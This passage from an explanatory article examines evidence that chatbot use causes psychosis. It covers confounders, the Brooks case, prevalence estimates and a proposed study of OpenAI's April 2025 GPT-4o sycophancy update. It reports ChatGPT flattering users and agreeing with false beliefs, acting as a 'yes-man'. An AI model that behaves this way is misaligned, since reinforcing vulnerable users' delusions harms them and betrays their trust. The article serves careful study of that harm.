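| Drugs and sleep | Risk rises with use even at the same drug intake and sleep | Drugs and lost sleep explain the difference | Chatbot use can change both |
| Stopping | Conviction falls sooner in people who stop | Stopping makes no difference | People may stop because they are recovering |
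| Rates | Users fall ill more often than similar non-users | Rates are the same | People at risk may seek out chatbots |

Sleep is especially hard to account for because it can be both a confounder and a mediator, like the CD4 counts that guided HIV treatment. An oncoming manic episode may keep someone awake and talking to a chatbot, but an exciting conversation may also keep them awake and bring on the episode. Brooks skipped meals, stayed up late and used more cannabis as the conversation became more stressful.

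Experts who know the details of a case can disagree about it. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. But Vasan judged him from a transcript, and the therapist first saw him in July, after he had stopped holding the belief.

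Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is weaker evidence than it seems that the chatbot caused the illness. Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of the reported cases may be acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly and often passes within weeks. Such a patient might have recovered just as soon if she had kept using the chatbot. Brooks's belief collapsed right after Gemini contradicted it, which is harder to explain as coincidence. This suggests that contrary evidence helped end the belief, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's agreement created it.

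Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that doctors ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs. They suggest asking how much patients use chatbots at night, whether the replies have influenced important beliefs, and how patients respond to a period without the chatbot. With the patient's consent, a doctor could also read the transcripts. These would establish the order of events more reliably than memory, but researchers would still need comparable records from people who stayed well.

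### How many people are affected?

The largest collections of cases don't include the total number of users, so they can't show how common such cases are. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, along with at least 14 deaths that others have linked to serious spirals. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times count of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Dramatic cases are also more likely to reach a journalist or a support group.

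Health records make it possible to estimate how common these cases are. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of 215,712 people receiving mental health care and classified 28 of them, about one in 7,700, as cases of AI psychosis. The true share could be higher, because the search could only find chatbot use that a clinician had written down, or lower, because a note linking the chatbot to the illness does not prove the link. The paper put another 28 patients, whose psychotic symptoms had AI-related content, in a separate category.

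Of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is consistent with GPT-4o being unusually harmful, but it would also happen if more patients were using chatbots or more doctors were asking about them.

OpenAI's figure is much larger. In 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that no outsider has validated this estimate and that it does not separate delusions involving AI from other psychosis. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

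The 0.07% also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. If 0.5% of users had a psychotic or bipolar illness and one in seven of them showed signs of it in a given week, the figure would be 0.07% even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many people with possible symptoms do talk to ChatGPT, so its replies to them matter, but the figure doesn't measure how many became ill because of it.

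### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, which would vary a chatbot's behaviour and see who becomes deluded. Researchers can sometimes learn instead from a change a company makes for its own reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. If users' beliefs grew more extreme during those days and stopped doing so after the withdrawal, that would be evidence that sycophancy affects beliefs.

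The best-known cases do not provide this evidence. Brooks began his conversation on 6 May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and Torres's conversations about simulations also date from May. Fortune (2026) attributes Brooks's case partly to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the New York Times article quoted by Slashdot describes ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer. The version that OpenAI restored was therefore still sycophantic, and comparing it with the withdrawn version would show only the effect of additional sycophancy.

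None of the counts above measures the update's effect on what users believed. A study that did would need to know which users received the update and when, and how certain the same people were of particular false claims before, during and after it. It would also need users of other chatbots over the same days, to allow for news events and other changes:

effect of the update = change among ChatGPT users − change among users of other chatbots

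If average certainty rose by 3 points among ChatGPT users and by 1 point among the others, the estimated effect of the update would be 2 points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the update. A study would also have to cover only a short period around the update, because OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations that year. DT Next dates that feature to February, and reports of delusional chats seemed to increase after OpenAI added it.

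Researchers would also have to run the test for π on both versions, using users with opposite opinions. They would need to count each version's false answers too, in case the update increased hallucination as well as sycophancy.

Detecting an effect on severe outcomes would require very large samples. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in an ordinary week and the update doubled this rate. A simple comparison would need about 34,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the update raised the rate by only a tenth, each group would need about 2.35 million. OpenAI has enough users for such a study, but outside researchers would need its data.

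Changes in everyday certainty would be easier to detect because they affect more people. But the update lasted only days, while Brooks's conversation lasted three weeks, so even a well-designed study that found no effect could not rule out harm from months of conversation with a sycophantic chatbot.
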